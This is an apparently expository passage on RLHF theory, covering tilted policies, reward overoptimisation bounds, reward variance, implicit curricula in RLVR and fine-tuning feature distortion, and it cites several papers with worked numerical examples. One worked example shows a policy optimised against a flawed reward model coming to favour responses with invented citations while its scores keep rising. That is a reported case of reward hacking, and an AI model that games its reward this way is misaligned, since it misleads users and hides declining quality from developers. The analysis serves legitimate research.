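For the earlier link $6u^2-u^4$, rewards of 0, 9 and $-27$ become about $-0.63$, 0.87 and $-0.99$. A terrible answer loses nearly every comparison, but each loss counts only once, so its low score no longer cancels the signal from the good answers. By numerical integration, the new label has a degree-2 Hermite coefficient of about 0.35, while the raw score's is zero. If the student's activation has a degree-2 part, plain online training in this example should need on the order of $d\log d$ comparisons to find the hidden direction, compared with $d^3$ scores.

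A proof would still have to control the noise and follow the network after the leads stop being small, when each comparison gets its own weight $S(-\Delta)$. It would also have to handle inputs that are far from independent, since real comparisons are between two answers to the same prompt. If the hidden direction depended only on the prompt, both answers would always have the same reward, and comparing them could not reveal the direction.

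## Following the learned reward into the policy trained on it

How much a reward model's errors harm the policy trained on it depends on which responses they affect and on the temperature.

### The tilted policy

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective at temperature $\beta$ is the tilted policy,

$$\pi_\beta(x)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\big],$$

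where $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $r(x)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\ln Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_\beta$.

The exponential also applies to the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 89.9 per cent of the reference policy's responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 0, and 10 per cent are good, with a true reward of 1. The remaining 0.1 per cent contain impressive but invented citations and have a true reward of $-1$. The reward model gives these a score of 2 and scores every other response correctly, so its mean squared error on reference data is only 0.009.

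| Policy | Share with invented citations | Average score from the reward model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 32% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Overestimating a response's reward by 3 multiplies that response's weight by $e^{3/\beta}$, which is about 20 at temperature 1 and $10^{13}$ at temperature 0.1. The true reward rises and then collapses, while the reward model's scores keep improving. This is called reward overoptimisation, and a developer who watched only the scores would miss it.

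### Three sources of lost reward

Higuchi and colleagues deal with this problem when they fit the readout in their second stage. They use ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) on $n$ fresh scored responses, again with exponential weights. They then tilt the reference policy with the learned reward at a deployment temperature $\beta_2$.

They compare the result with a policy tilted by the true reward at a target temperature $\beta^*$, rather than with the single best response, because people rarely want a language model to give the same response every time. In their model, $x$ is a prompt and response together, so tilting changes how common different prompts are as well as different responses. A deployed language model doesn't control which prompts it receives.

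The learned reward here is a polynomial, and unlike the true reward it may rise without limit in some direction. The exponential would then outgrow the Gaussian density, leaving no valid policy. Higuchi and colleagues therefore exclude responses that lie too far out along the hidden direction and the student's features, outside a ball of radius $R$. With a subscript $R$ for policies restricted to this ball and a hat for the learned one, the loss in true reward splits into

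$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\beta^*}}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\beta_2}}[r]}_{\text{temperature mismatch}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\beta_2}}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\beta_2,R}}[r]}_{\text{truncation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\beta_2,R}}[r]-\mathbb E_{\hat\pi_{\beta_2,R}}[r]}_{\text{learning error}}.$$

The mismatch term depends only on the shape of the true reward near its maximum. If the reward at distance $t$ from the peak is about $B-ct^2$, the tilted policy there has a density proportional to $e^{-ct^2/\beta}$, a Gaussian with variance $\beta/2c$. The average shortfall below $B$ is then $c\cdot\beta/2c=\beta/2$, regardless of the peak's sharpness $c$. Deploying at $\beta=0.3$ when the target is $\beta=0.1$ therefore loses about $(0.3-0.1)/2=0.1$. For the earlier link $6u^2-u^4$, which has two such peaks, a more precise calculation gives 0.11. A flatter peak, where the reward falls as $t^4$,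 halves the loss.

Truncation usually has a smaller effect. It changes the average true reward by at most $\sqrt{\alpha V}/(1-\alpha)$, where $V$ is the variance of the true reward under $\pi_{\beta_2}$ and $\alpha$ is the share of that policy's responses outside the ball. At temperature 0.3 with a quadratic peak, leaving out 1 per cent of responses changes the average by no more than about 0.02.

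### From prediction error to policy error

To bound the learning error, Higuchi and colleagues move gradually from the true reward to the learned one, using $r_t=r+t(\hat r-r)$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. Let $\pi_t$ be the policy tilted by $r_t$. Along this path, the average true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\beta_2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}\big(r,\;\hat r-r\big).$$

An error therefore matters only if it is correlated with the true reward on responses that the intermediate policies give. Adding a constant to every score does nothing. The density-ratio lemma turns this into a bound:

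$$|\text{learning error}|\le\frac{2M\Lambda}{\beta_2}\,\min_c\sqrt{\mathbb E_\nu\big[(\hat r-r-c)^2\big]},\qquad \Lambda=\int_0^1\sqrt{\mathbb E_\nu\big[(\pi_t/\nu)^2\big]}\,dt.$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute value of the true reward in the ball, and $\nu$ is the distribution of responses used to measure the regression error. The coverage factor $\Lambda$ is at least 1 and grows when the policies on the path favour responses that are rare under $\nu$.

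In the citations example, the regression is unweighted, so $\nu$ is the reference policy. The root-mean-square error is 0.095 and $M=1$. At temperature 1, $\Lambda$ is about 1.1 and the bound is 0.21, while the actual loss is 0.007. At temperature 0.1, $\Lambda$ is about 8 and the bound rises to 15, although no policy can lose more than 2 when rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. The lemma is right about what makes the error dangerous, but its bound is much larger than the loss in both cases.

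### Weighting by labels or by a proxy

Higuchi and colleagues analyse two ways to choose the regression weights. The simpler uses the observed score $y$, as in feature learning, with weights $e^{y/\beta_2}$. If the noise doesn't depend on the response, $\nu$ is then exactly the truncated target policy at temperature $\beta_2$. Scores raised by noise get extra weight, so the fit overestimates the reward, but by the same amount for every response, which doesn't affect the policy. With noise between $-1$ and 1 and a temperature of 0.3, the overestimate is 0.70.

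For a true reward with a quadratic peak, their Theorem 5.3 bounds the learning error, up to a constant, by

$$M\Lambda\left[\beta_2^{-1.75}\Big(\frac1N+\varepsilon\Big)+\beta_2^{-1.375}(n\delta)^{-1/4}\right]$$

with probability at least $1-4\delta$. The part with $1/N+\varepsilon$ reflects how well $N$ neurons can represent the reward when the recovered ones have an overlap of $1-\varepsilon$ with the hidden direction. The other part comes from having only $n$ scores, and halving it takes 16 times as many.

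The alternative is to take the weights from a proxy reward $\tilde r$, using $e^{\tilde r(x)/\beta_2}$. Higuchi and colleagues consider this closer to practical pipelines, which compute weights from a learned model. Theorem 5.4 gives the corresponding bound:

$$M\Lambda\left[\frac{\mathcal C^{1/2}}{\beta_2}\Big(\frac1N+\varepsilon\Big)+\frac{\mathcal C^{1/4}}{\beta_2}(n\delta)^{-1/4}\right],\qquad \mathcal C=\frac{e^{\max\tilde r/\beta_2}}{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[e^{\tilde r(x)/\beta_2}\big]},$$

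with the maximum and the average taken inside the ball. The new factor $\mathcal C$ is the largest weight divided by the average weight. If it is large, a few responses that the proxy happens to like dominate the regression.

Proxy weights can be far more concentrated than label weights. The true reward depends on one direction, so its best responses form thin slabs that are unrestricted in every other direction. The proxy may depend on all $D$ directions that the features span, so its best responses may fill only a small ball around one point, with a volume proportional to $\beta_2^D$. Higuchi and colleagues therefore get a worst-case bound on $\mathcal C$ proportional to $\beta_2^{-D}$. At temperature $\beta_2=0.5$ with $D=10$, this factor is about 1,000, so as few as 100 or so of 100,000 scored responses could have any real influence. The coverage factor $\Lambda$ may also be larger, since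 the responses that the proxy scores highest need not be the ones that the target policy gives.

### How much the bound guarantees

With the worst-case $\mathcal C$, the bound multiplies the approximation error by $\beta_2^{-(1+D/2)}$. The table shows this factor at temperature 0.5, without constants or the coverage factor.

| Weights | $D=10$ | $D=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, quadratic peak | 3.4 | 3.4 |
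| Proxy, worst case | 64 | about $2\times10^{15}$ |
| Proxy with a single quadratic peak inside the ball | 11 | about $7\times10^7$ |

The last row uses Higuchi and colleagues' remark that a smooth peak reduces the exponent in $\mathcal C$ from $D$ to $D/2$. That helps a great deal, but no realistic amount of data or width makes the result useful in 100 dimensions.

A dimension of 100 is modest, because $D$ can be as large as the number of neurons plus one, up to the number of inputs. The span contains the hidden direction and the features of all the neurons, and the recovery theorem guarantees only that a constant fraction of the neurons recover the hidden direction. The others may point anywhere. Adding neurons reduces $1/N$, but every two new dimensions double the worst-case factor at temperature 0.5.

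The label-weighted bound also depends on dimension. The radius $R$ has to be at least about $\sqrt D$, and $M$ is the largest absolute reward in the ball, including rewards for responses that a good policy would almost never give. For $6u^2-u^4$, $M$ is 40 at $R=\sqrt{10}$ and 9,400 at $R=10$. The unstated constants also depend on the radius and the frozen features. The theorems require a sufficiently low temperature, but no threshold is given, so 0.5 may be too high.

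These are upper bounds on the loss, so a factor of $10^{15}$ doesn't show that proxy weighting does any damage. Higuchi and colleagues write that the extra factors identify a statistical mechanism behind reward overoptimisation, but the paper proves no lower bound, so the factors show only how it could happen. The theorem also uses a poor proxy, with trained features but a readout still at its random starting values. Higuchi and colleagues say the argument extends to a proxy that developers update in several rounds, which would be a fairer test.

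The most useful consequence is a way to choose the temperature. They suggest fixing a tolerance for the learning error, finding the temperatures at which the bound stays within it, and deploying at the one with the smallest loss from mismatch and truncation. Suppose the target is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.1, and everything in the approximation part except the power of $\beta_2$ comes to 0.001. With label weighting, any temperature above 0.07 is then acceptable, including the target. With proxy weighting and $D=10$, the temperature must be at least 0.46, and the loss from mismatch is about 0.18. Better features or more scores lower the limit. A developer couldn't calculate this limit, though, because the coverage factor depends on the unknown true reward.

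### From training prompts to new prompts

Even with a perfect reward, a policy trained on a limited set of prompts may do badly on others. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, analyse this for a true reward linear in known features, $r(x)=c^*\cdot\phi(x)$. Their policies are tilted policies at temperature 1, with coefficients $c$ in place of $c^*$. They call the analysis end-to-end because it bounds the value of the trained policy directly, without using an estimate of the reward. But they assume training has access to the true reward, so the analysis leaves out reward-model error.

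The gradient of their objective has a simple form,

$$\nabla J(c)=V(c)\,(c^*-c),$$

where $V(c)$ is the covariance matrix of the features over the current policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. Gradient ascent stops when the remaining error $c^*-c$ lies only in directions in which those features never vary. The policy is then optimal on the training prompts, although it may still go wrong on a new prompt whose responses do differ in those directions.

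If the features vary in every direction, $c^*$ is the only stopping point when there are enough prompts. With 100 features, and feature vectors and true coefficients of length at most 1, the number given by the theorem for 95 per cent confidence is about two billion prompts, even if the variance is spread evenly.

Li and colleagues therefore turn to a weaker condition, feature coverage. Every response's feature vector must lie close to the space of directions that vary in the training data, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ for $n$ prompts. Up to logarithms, the shortfall after $T$ steps is then of order

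$$n^{-1/2}+T^{-1/4}\ \text{ for gradient ascent},\qquad n^{-1/2}+T^{-1/8}\ \text{ for its stochastic version}.$$

Training on $n$ prompts would need $n^2$ or $n^4$ steps for the optimisation error to match the statistical error. With 1,000 prompts, that means a million or a trillion steps. In simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, the shortfall shrank at about the predicted rate as $n$ grew.

The bound is called dimension-free because the number of features doesn't appear in the rate. That number still affects the constant, which contains the reciprocal of the smallest non-zero variance. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and vary in $m$ directions, that variance is at most $1/m$. For $m=100$ and true coefficients of length at most 1, the bound exceeds 1 until there are more than about 86,000 prompts. Feature coverage is also a strong assumption, since it rules out new prompts that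 depend on something that never varied in the training prompts.

### When an accurate reward trains slowly

The matrix $V(c)$ also slows training. The gradient is weak in directions in which the current policy's responses hardly differ, even if the policy is far from optimal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, without assuming that developers reach the tilted policy exactly. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt. This variance is low when the policy's likely responses get nearly the same score.

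For a policy that gives each response its own adjustable number $z_i$, with $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{z_i}$, the argument takes one line. If $\bar r$ is the average reward, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E_\pi[r]}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i(r_i-\bar r),\qquad \sum_i\pi_i^2(r_i-\bar r)^2\le\sum_i\pi_i(r_i-\bar r)^2=\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r].$$

The squared length of the gradient is never larger than the reward variance. This bound doesn't depend on accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly.

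A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too when the variance is low. For any policy that generates text token by token, gradient flow on the RLHF objective needs a time of at least order

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, whether it is the proxy or the true one. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. The constant depends on the length of the responses and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights.

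They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with another that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast. The second model gives a high score to a single good response and misranks the rest. They further prove that the starting policy can determine which of two reward models works faster, since a large difference in a response's score doesn't help if the policy almost never gives that response. Both theorems apply only to policies that have a separate number for each response and are trained with exact gradients.

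A case with three answers shows the effect. The policy gives them with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model scores them 0, 0.05 and 0.1, in the right order. The other scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, with the best two swapped. Under gradient flow on the $z_i$ with no penalty, the true reward $g$ rises at the rate

$$\sum_i\pi_i^2\,(g_i-\bar g)(r_i-\bar r).$$

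| | Correct order | Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0.05, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0.9 |
| Reward variance at the start | 0.00057 | 0.081 |
| Initial rise in true reward per unit time | 0.00071 | 0.0086 |

The misordered model starts about 12 times faster because early progress comes from moving away from the first answer, which both models reward. In a rough numerical solution, its true reward peaks at about 0.6 near time 19, when the accurate model has reached only 0.09, and then falls towards 0.5 as the policy settles on the second-best answer. The accurate model overtakes it at around time 120 and continues towards 1.

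### Whether rescaling removes the effect

The other model's initial advantage in this example comes almost entirely from the small scale of the accurate model's scores. Multiplying those scores by 10 turns them into the true rewards and shrinks the advantage from a factor of 12 to 1.2. Giving both models the same variance under the starting policy reduces it to 1.005. A larger learning rate for the accurate model would also have closed the gap. This matters in practice because comparisons don't fix the scale of a learned reward.

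Razin and colleagues accept that multiplying rewards by a constant multiplies the variance by the square of that constant, and they put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale. The variance on each prompt can still differ between models, because a reward model can have a wide range of scores overall while barely separating the responses that a particular policy tends to give.

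Rescaling for each prompt separately would correct that, but it can't create differences between sampled answers that have the same score. If training samples eight answers from the policy above, all eight will be the first answer 43 per cent of the time, and their scores will then be identical on any scale. Rescaling also amplifies any noise in the scores. If the objective penalises leaving the reference policy, multiplying the rewards by 10 amounts to dividing the temperature by 10, so it speeds up training but also makes overoptimisation more likely.

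In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a separate high-quality reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the starting policy and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a low-variance reward that ranked answers exactly as the stand-in did, by shrinking the differences between the stand-in's scores.

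| Reward used to train the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Simulated human scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated human scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

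Training on the compressed scores raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than training directly on the simulated human scores. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and $-0.40$ with accuracy. It correlated most strongly with an average of the two, at 0.94. These coefficients come from only a handful of reward models, including the compressed one, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward. They note that the relationship with accuracy can differ for other sets of models.

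With longer training, the gains from the learned reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. The more accurate models also reached a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy. So in ranking reward models, variance can matter more than accuracy if the number of training steps is fixed, but accuracy is the better guide if the limit is on how far the policy may move.

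A second experiment used four public reward models, with up to 8 billion weights, to train several policies with up to 3 billion. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. This is harder to explain by differences in reward scale, because each reward model keeps the same scale for every policy. Training on the reward model with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most for every policy, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the highest true reward.

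### Rewards that check only the final answer

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the policy succeeds with probability $s$ and the reward is 1 or 0, the reward variance is $s(1-s)$, which is close to zero when the policy almost never or almost always solves the problem. A long problem may therefore provide almost no signal at the start of training, even though the reward is perfectly accurate.

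*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) works out how training can get past this. The task is to start from one of $d$ states and apply $L$ given operations in order, with a reward only if the final state is right. The policy is a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its frozen part can already apply a single operation, and its trained part, attention, has to learn which operation comes next. Symmetry reduces the training of attention to the growth of essentially one number.

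Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated state. The success rate is then approximately $1/d+\Delta^L$, and the gradient is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The factor $\Delta^L$ makes the gradient small while the policy is still unreliable at single steps, and the factor $1-\Delta$ makes it small once there is little left to learn.

| Margin $\Delta$ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
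|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

Short problems provide nearly all of the signal at first. They improve attention, which the longer problems share, until the longer ones have a usable gradient of their own. Huang and colleagues call this progression an implicit curriculum, because nobody schedules the problems from easy to hard. (The table gives every length the same margin. In their network, attention is initially spread over all $L$ operations, so longer problems also start with a smaller margin.)

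How well the handover works depends on the gaps between lengths. Suppose each length in the training mixture is $R$ times the previous one, and let $C$ be the length of the shortest, which is a constant set by how strongly the frozen part knows single operations. If $R$ grows with $d$, the shorter problems are almost perfectly solved before the next length provides any signal. By then their own gradient has nearly vanished, and the wait is proportional to $d^{\,C-1}$. If $R$ is a constant of at least 2, the wait is at most proportional to

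$$d^{\,C\left(1-\frac{C}{C+R}\right)-1}.$$

Both expressions omit a common factor and logarithms. For $C=10$, the wait grows as $d^{9}$ when the gaps are very large, at most as $d^{4}$ when $R=10$, and at most as $d^{0.67}$ when $R=2$. In either case, the success rate on a new length rises from 1 to 99 per cent comparatively quickly once it starts to improve. A developer who saw this plateau and jump might conclude that the model had suddenly gained a new ability, although attention had been improving throughout.

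Supervised fine-tuning avoids this difficulty on the same task because it corrects every intermediate state. Huang and colleagues prove that it learns long problems where training from final answers alone starts with an exponentially small gradient.

They tested the prediction on multiplication with two language models, of 1.5 and 4 billion weights. The smaller model's accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it was trained only on five-digit numbers, but passed 90 per cent within 100 steps when it was trained on three or four digits. When they mixed all lengths from three to nine digits, accuracy improved on one length after another. Mixtures with larger gaps between lengths produced long plateaus, and accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

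For the smaller model, both mixtures ended at nine digits, so that comparison isolates the effect of the gaps fairly well. For the larger model, the mixture with small gaps ended at 10 digits and the other at 18, so the hardest problems also differed in difficulty. A length that stays at zero until the end of the run confirms the plateau but not the jump that should follow it.

The theory also assumes that a wrong sequence of operations almost never reaches the right final state. Otherwise, the reward would reinforce shortcuts along with correct reasoning, and attention could settle on the wrong operations. The proof therefore covers only tasks in which a correct final answer is good evidence of correct steps.

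## Analysing fine-tuning that reuses pretrained features

Fine-tuning minimises the same loss as training from scratch on the same data, but it can reach a different solution because it starts from weights that contain features learned for other tasks. The simplest analyses assume these features include everything the new task needs, at least approximately, and determine whether fine-tuning keeps them.

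### Feature distortion

In 2022 developers usually fine-tuned every weight if they had the resources. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared this full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the readout and freezes the features. Full fine-tuning did better on inputs like the training data but often did worse on inputs unlike that data. They explained the difference with a two-layer linear network, $f(x)=v\cdot Bx$, where $B$ holds the pretrained features and $v$ is a new readout initialised randomly or at zero.

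The gradient for $B$ is a sum of terms that each contain a training input, so $Bu$ never changes if the direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in the directions that the data cover, but the same readout is applied to both the changed and unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

Take $f(x)=v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$ with the target $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has already produced the perfect feature, $b=(1,1)$, so the readout only has to rise from 0.1 to 1. Suppose every training input lies along $x_1$. Gradient flow conserves $b_1^2-v^2$, as in the two-weight network, so at the end of training

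$$b_1^2-v^2=1-0.01=0.99,\qquad v\,b_1=1.$$

The solution is $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$, while $b_2$ is still 1. The network now fits its training data exactly, but for the input $(0,1)$ it predicts 0.79 when the right answer is 1. Linear probing moves $v$ to 1, which makes the network exact on every input.

Stopping early doesn't help, because the prediction for $(0,1)$ equals $v$, which rises from 0.1 to 0.79 and gets no closer to 1 than that. If the readout starts too large, the prediction ends too high. For example, fine-tuning from $v=2$ ends at $v\approx1.82$.

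Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for data that leave enough directions uncovered. At every moment of fine-tuning, the mean squared error $L_{\rm ood}$ on the new distribution satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\rm ood}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left[\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\|w_*\|)}{(1+\|w_*\|)^2}-\varepsilon\right],\qquad \varphi^2=\big|(v_0\cdot v_*)^2-(v_*\cdot v_*)^2\big|.$$

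Here $v_0$ and $v_*$ are the starting and ideal readouts, $w_*$ holds the target's coefficients, $k$ is the number of features, and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. The number $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest mean square of the new inputs along any direction, and $\theta$ is the largest angle between the space spanned by the features and the directions missing from the training data.

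To apply the theorem to the example, we rescale the feature to length 1, keep the same starting function and add an irrelevant third input. If the new inputs have a mean square of 1 in every direction, the bound is 0.24. Fine-tuning ends with a root-mean-square error of 0.37, so the bound is reasonably tight here.

Worse features make the bound weaker, which seems backwards. Kumar and colleagues explain that errors in the features and the distortion from fine-tuning can cancel out, although they expect this to be rare. In the example, this happens if pretraining leaves $b=(0.8,1)$. Probing then sets $v=1.25$ and predicts 1.25 for the unseen input, while fine-tuning from $v=0.1$ predicts 0.86, which is closer to the correct value.

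Another, more dependable advantage of fine-tuning is that it can correct imperfect features where there are data. Suppose there are three inputs and the target is their sum, so the right prediction is 1 in each direction. Pretraining leaves $b=(1.1,\,0.9,\,1)$, and the training data cover the first two directions equally but miss the third.

| Method | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3, unseen |
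|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Full fine-tuning from $v=0.1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The last row is the remedy Kumar and colleagues recommend. Once probing has found a good readout, the remaining errors are small, so full fine-tuning barely has to move the features. Their proof that this avoids distortion covers only perfect features, where probing alone is already exact. For imperfect features, they proved a lower bound on the error of fine-tuning but no upper bound.

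### The evidence from image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on pretrained image classifiers with ten kinds of shift between training and test images. In one, the network trains on images of black bears and sloth bears and is tested on images of brown bears and polar bears. In another, it trains on sketches and is tested on photographs and paintings.

| Method | Average accuracy on images like the training data | Average accuracy on shifted images |
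|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Probing's seven-point lead over fine-tuning on shifted images comes mostly from three of the ten shifts, where it led by 18 to 24 points. It won five others by 2.5 to 5.9 points. Fine-tuning won the remaining two, in which the test set closely resembles the training set. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted images to decide when to stop training, fine-tuning reached only 61.3 per cent accuracy, against 67.1 per cent for probing.

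The theory also requires the pretrained features to be good. In a test of this requirement using a weaker pretrained model on the animal images, fine-tuning beat probing on the shifted images too, by 71 per cent to 66.

They also tested the explanation more directly by measuring how far the features moved. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar examples by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted examples by 0.0167. The familiar features moved further, as predicted, but the gap is small. In the linear model, features don't move at all in unseen directions, whereas here the features of shifted images moved 89 per cent as far as those of familiar ones, presumably because real images share most of their directions with the training data. Probing first reduced both distances to about 0.001, which supports the remedy more clearly than the explanation.

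The explicit reward models described earlier also add a new readout to pretrained features, so feature distortion could affect their scores for answers unlike the ones people judged. But Kumar and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

### What the data leave untouched

A year earlier, Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, had studied the case in which fine-tuning keeps the old readout as well as the old features. For a single layer of weights they start from a known formula. If pretraining ends at coefficients $c_S$ and the new task has true coefficients $c_T$, fine-tuning ends at

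$$P_\perp c_S+P_\parallel c_T,$$

where $P_\parallel$ projects onto the directions the new data cover and $P_\perp$ onto the rest. This accounts for the earlier tone example, where training moved the weights from $(0.8,\,0)$ to $(0.82,\,0.06)$. The data cover only the direction $(1,3)$ and fix that part at $(0.1,\,0.3)$. The perpendicular part of the starting weights, $(0.72,\,-0.24)$, survives unchanged.

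The error therefore depends only on how the two tasks differ in the uncovered directions, weighted by how much new inputs vary there. Shachaf and colleagues checked this on pairs of digit-recognition tasks with 15 training examples each. Their bound, which accounts for the directions in which the data vary, correlated more strongly with accuracy after fine-tuning than the squared distance between tasks did ($R^2$ of 0.89 versus 0.68).

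Depth changes what survives. In a linear network with $L$ layers that began pretraining from very small weights, fine-tuning multiplies the untouched part by

$$\left(\frac{\|c_{\rm end}\|}{\|c_S\|}\right)^{(L-1)/L},$$

where $c_{\rm end}$ holds the coefficients after fine-tuning. Suppose pretraining taught $x_1+x_2$, the new task is $2x_1+2x_2$, and the data again cover only $x_1$. A single layer predicts 1 for the input $(0,1)$, two layers predict 1.30 and three predict 1.45. With more layers, the prediction approaches the right answer, 2. A deep network carries over the direction of the pretrained function and adjusts its size, so fine-tuning can succeed even when the old and new coefficients are far apart.

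Shachaf and colleagues also proved that fine-tuning one of these deep linear networks with its first layer frozen can only rescale the old function, which seems to contradict the case for linear probing. For example, a network that learned $x_1+x_2$ can never learn $x_1-x_2$ this way, however much data it gets. This is because pretraining on one task from tiny weights leaves all the hidden neurons with the same feature, so a new readout has no other features to combine.

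The results differ because Kumar and colleagues assume that pretraining has supplied every feature the new task needs. Linear probing is safe only when this assumption holds. Shachaf and colleagues suggest pretraining on several tasks or from larger initial weights, so that the frozen layer contains more than one feature.

### Choosing among pretrained features

Pretraining on a broad mixture of tasks may produce far more features than one new task needs. Fine-tuning then has to select among them, and this selection is hard to study in the networks above. In a diagonal linear network, theorists can treat each input as a feature and its coefficient after pretraining as a measure of how strongly the network learned it.

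Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out which solution such a network reaches when pretraining starts from vanishingly small weights. They found that fine-tuning favours features learned strongly in pretraining and adds only a few new ones where it needs them. Training on both tasks at once favours reuse less strongly. In their approximation for joint training, a feature with coefficients $c$ and $c'$ on the two tasks contributes a penalty of $2\sqrt{c^2+c'^2}$. Giving a feature a coefficient of 1 on one task therefore adds 0.83 to the penalty if the feature already has a coefficient of 1 on the other task, and 2 if the other task doesn't use it. The ratio between these two increases is 2.4, much smaller than fine-tuning typically produces.

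Lippl and Lindsey also described a bias they call nested feature selection, in which the network relies on a few of its pretrained features and ignores the others. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, 40 of which mattered in pretraining, the new task used only a few of those 40. Diagonal networks benefited only when all the weights were scaled down before fine-tuning. ReLU networks benefited without scaling, although Lippl and Lindsey say they saw this before they derived the penalty that explains it. That penalty also rests on the assumption that fine-tuning finds the solution with the smallest change in weights.

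Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extend this analysis to pretraining from weights of any size. Each input has a positive and a negative pathway, so its coefficient is $v_+w_+-v_-w_-$, where the $w$s are first-layer weights and the $v$s are readout weights. Both pathways start at the same values $w$ and $v$, described by two numbers:

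$$A=w^2+v^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{w^2-v^2}{w^2+v^2}.$$

The absolute scale $A$ measures how large the weights are. The relative scale $\lambda$ runs from $-1$, where only the readout is non-zero, to 1, where only the first layer is. After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues set both first-layer weights of each input to the sum $w_++w_-$, which makes the network's output zero again. They also reset the readout to $\gamma$, the third parameter.

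Let $c_i^{\rm pre}$ be the coefficient of input $i$ after pretraining. Their main theorem says that if gradient flow then fits the new data perfectly, it does so with the coefficients $c_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\frac{s_i}{4}\,g\!\left(\frac{2c_i}{s_i}\right),\qquad g(z)=1-\sqrt{1+z^2}+z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}(z),$$

$$s_i=2A(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+\big(c_i^{\rm pre}/A\big)^2}\right)+\gamma^2.$$

(The derivation implies $2\gamma^2$ in the last term, but this makes no difference when the readout restarts at zero.) Apart from a constant factor, this is the penalty that Woodworth and colleagues found for training from scratch, with $s_i/4$ in place of $\alpha^2$. Pretraining therefore gives each feature its own effective starting size, and using a feature adds less to the penalty when its $s_i$ is large.

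When $A=0.01$, $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=0$, a feature that pretraining learned at strength 1 has $s_i=0.02\,(1+100.005)=2.02$, and the penalty for giving it a weight of 1 is about 0.23. A feature that pretraining didn't learn has $s_i=0.04$, and the penalty for the same weight is about 1.81, nearly eight times as large.

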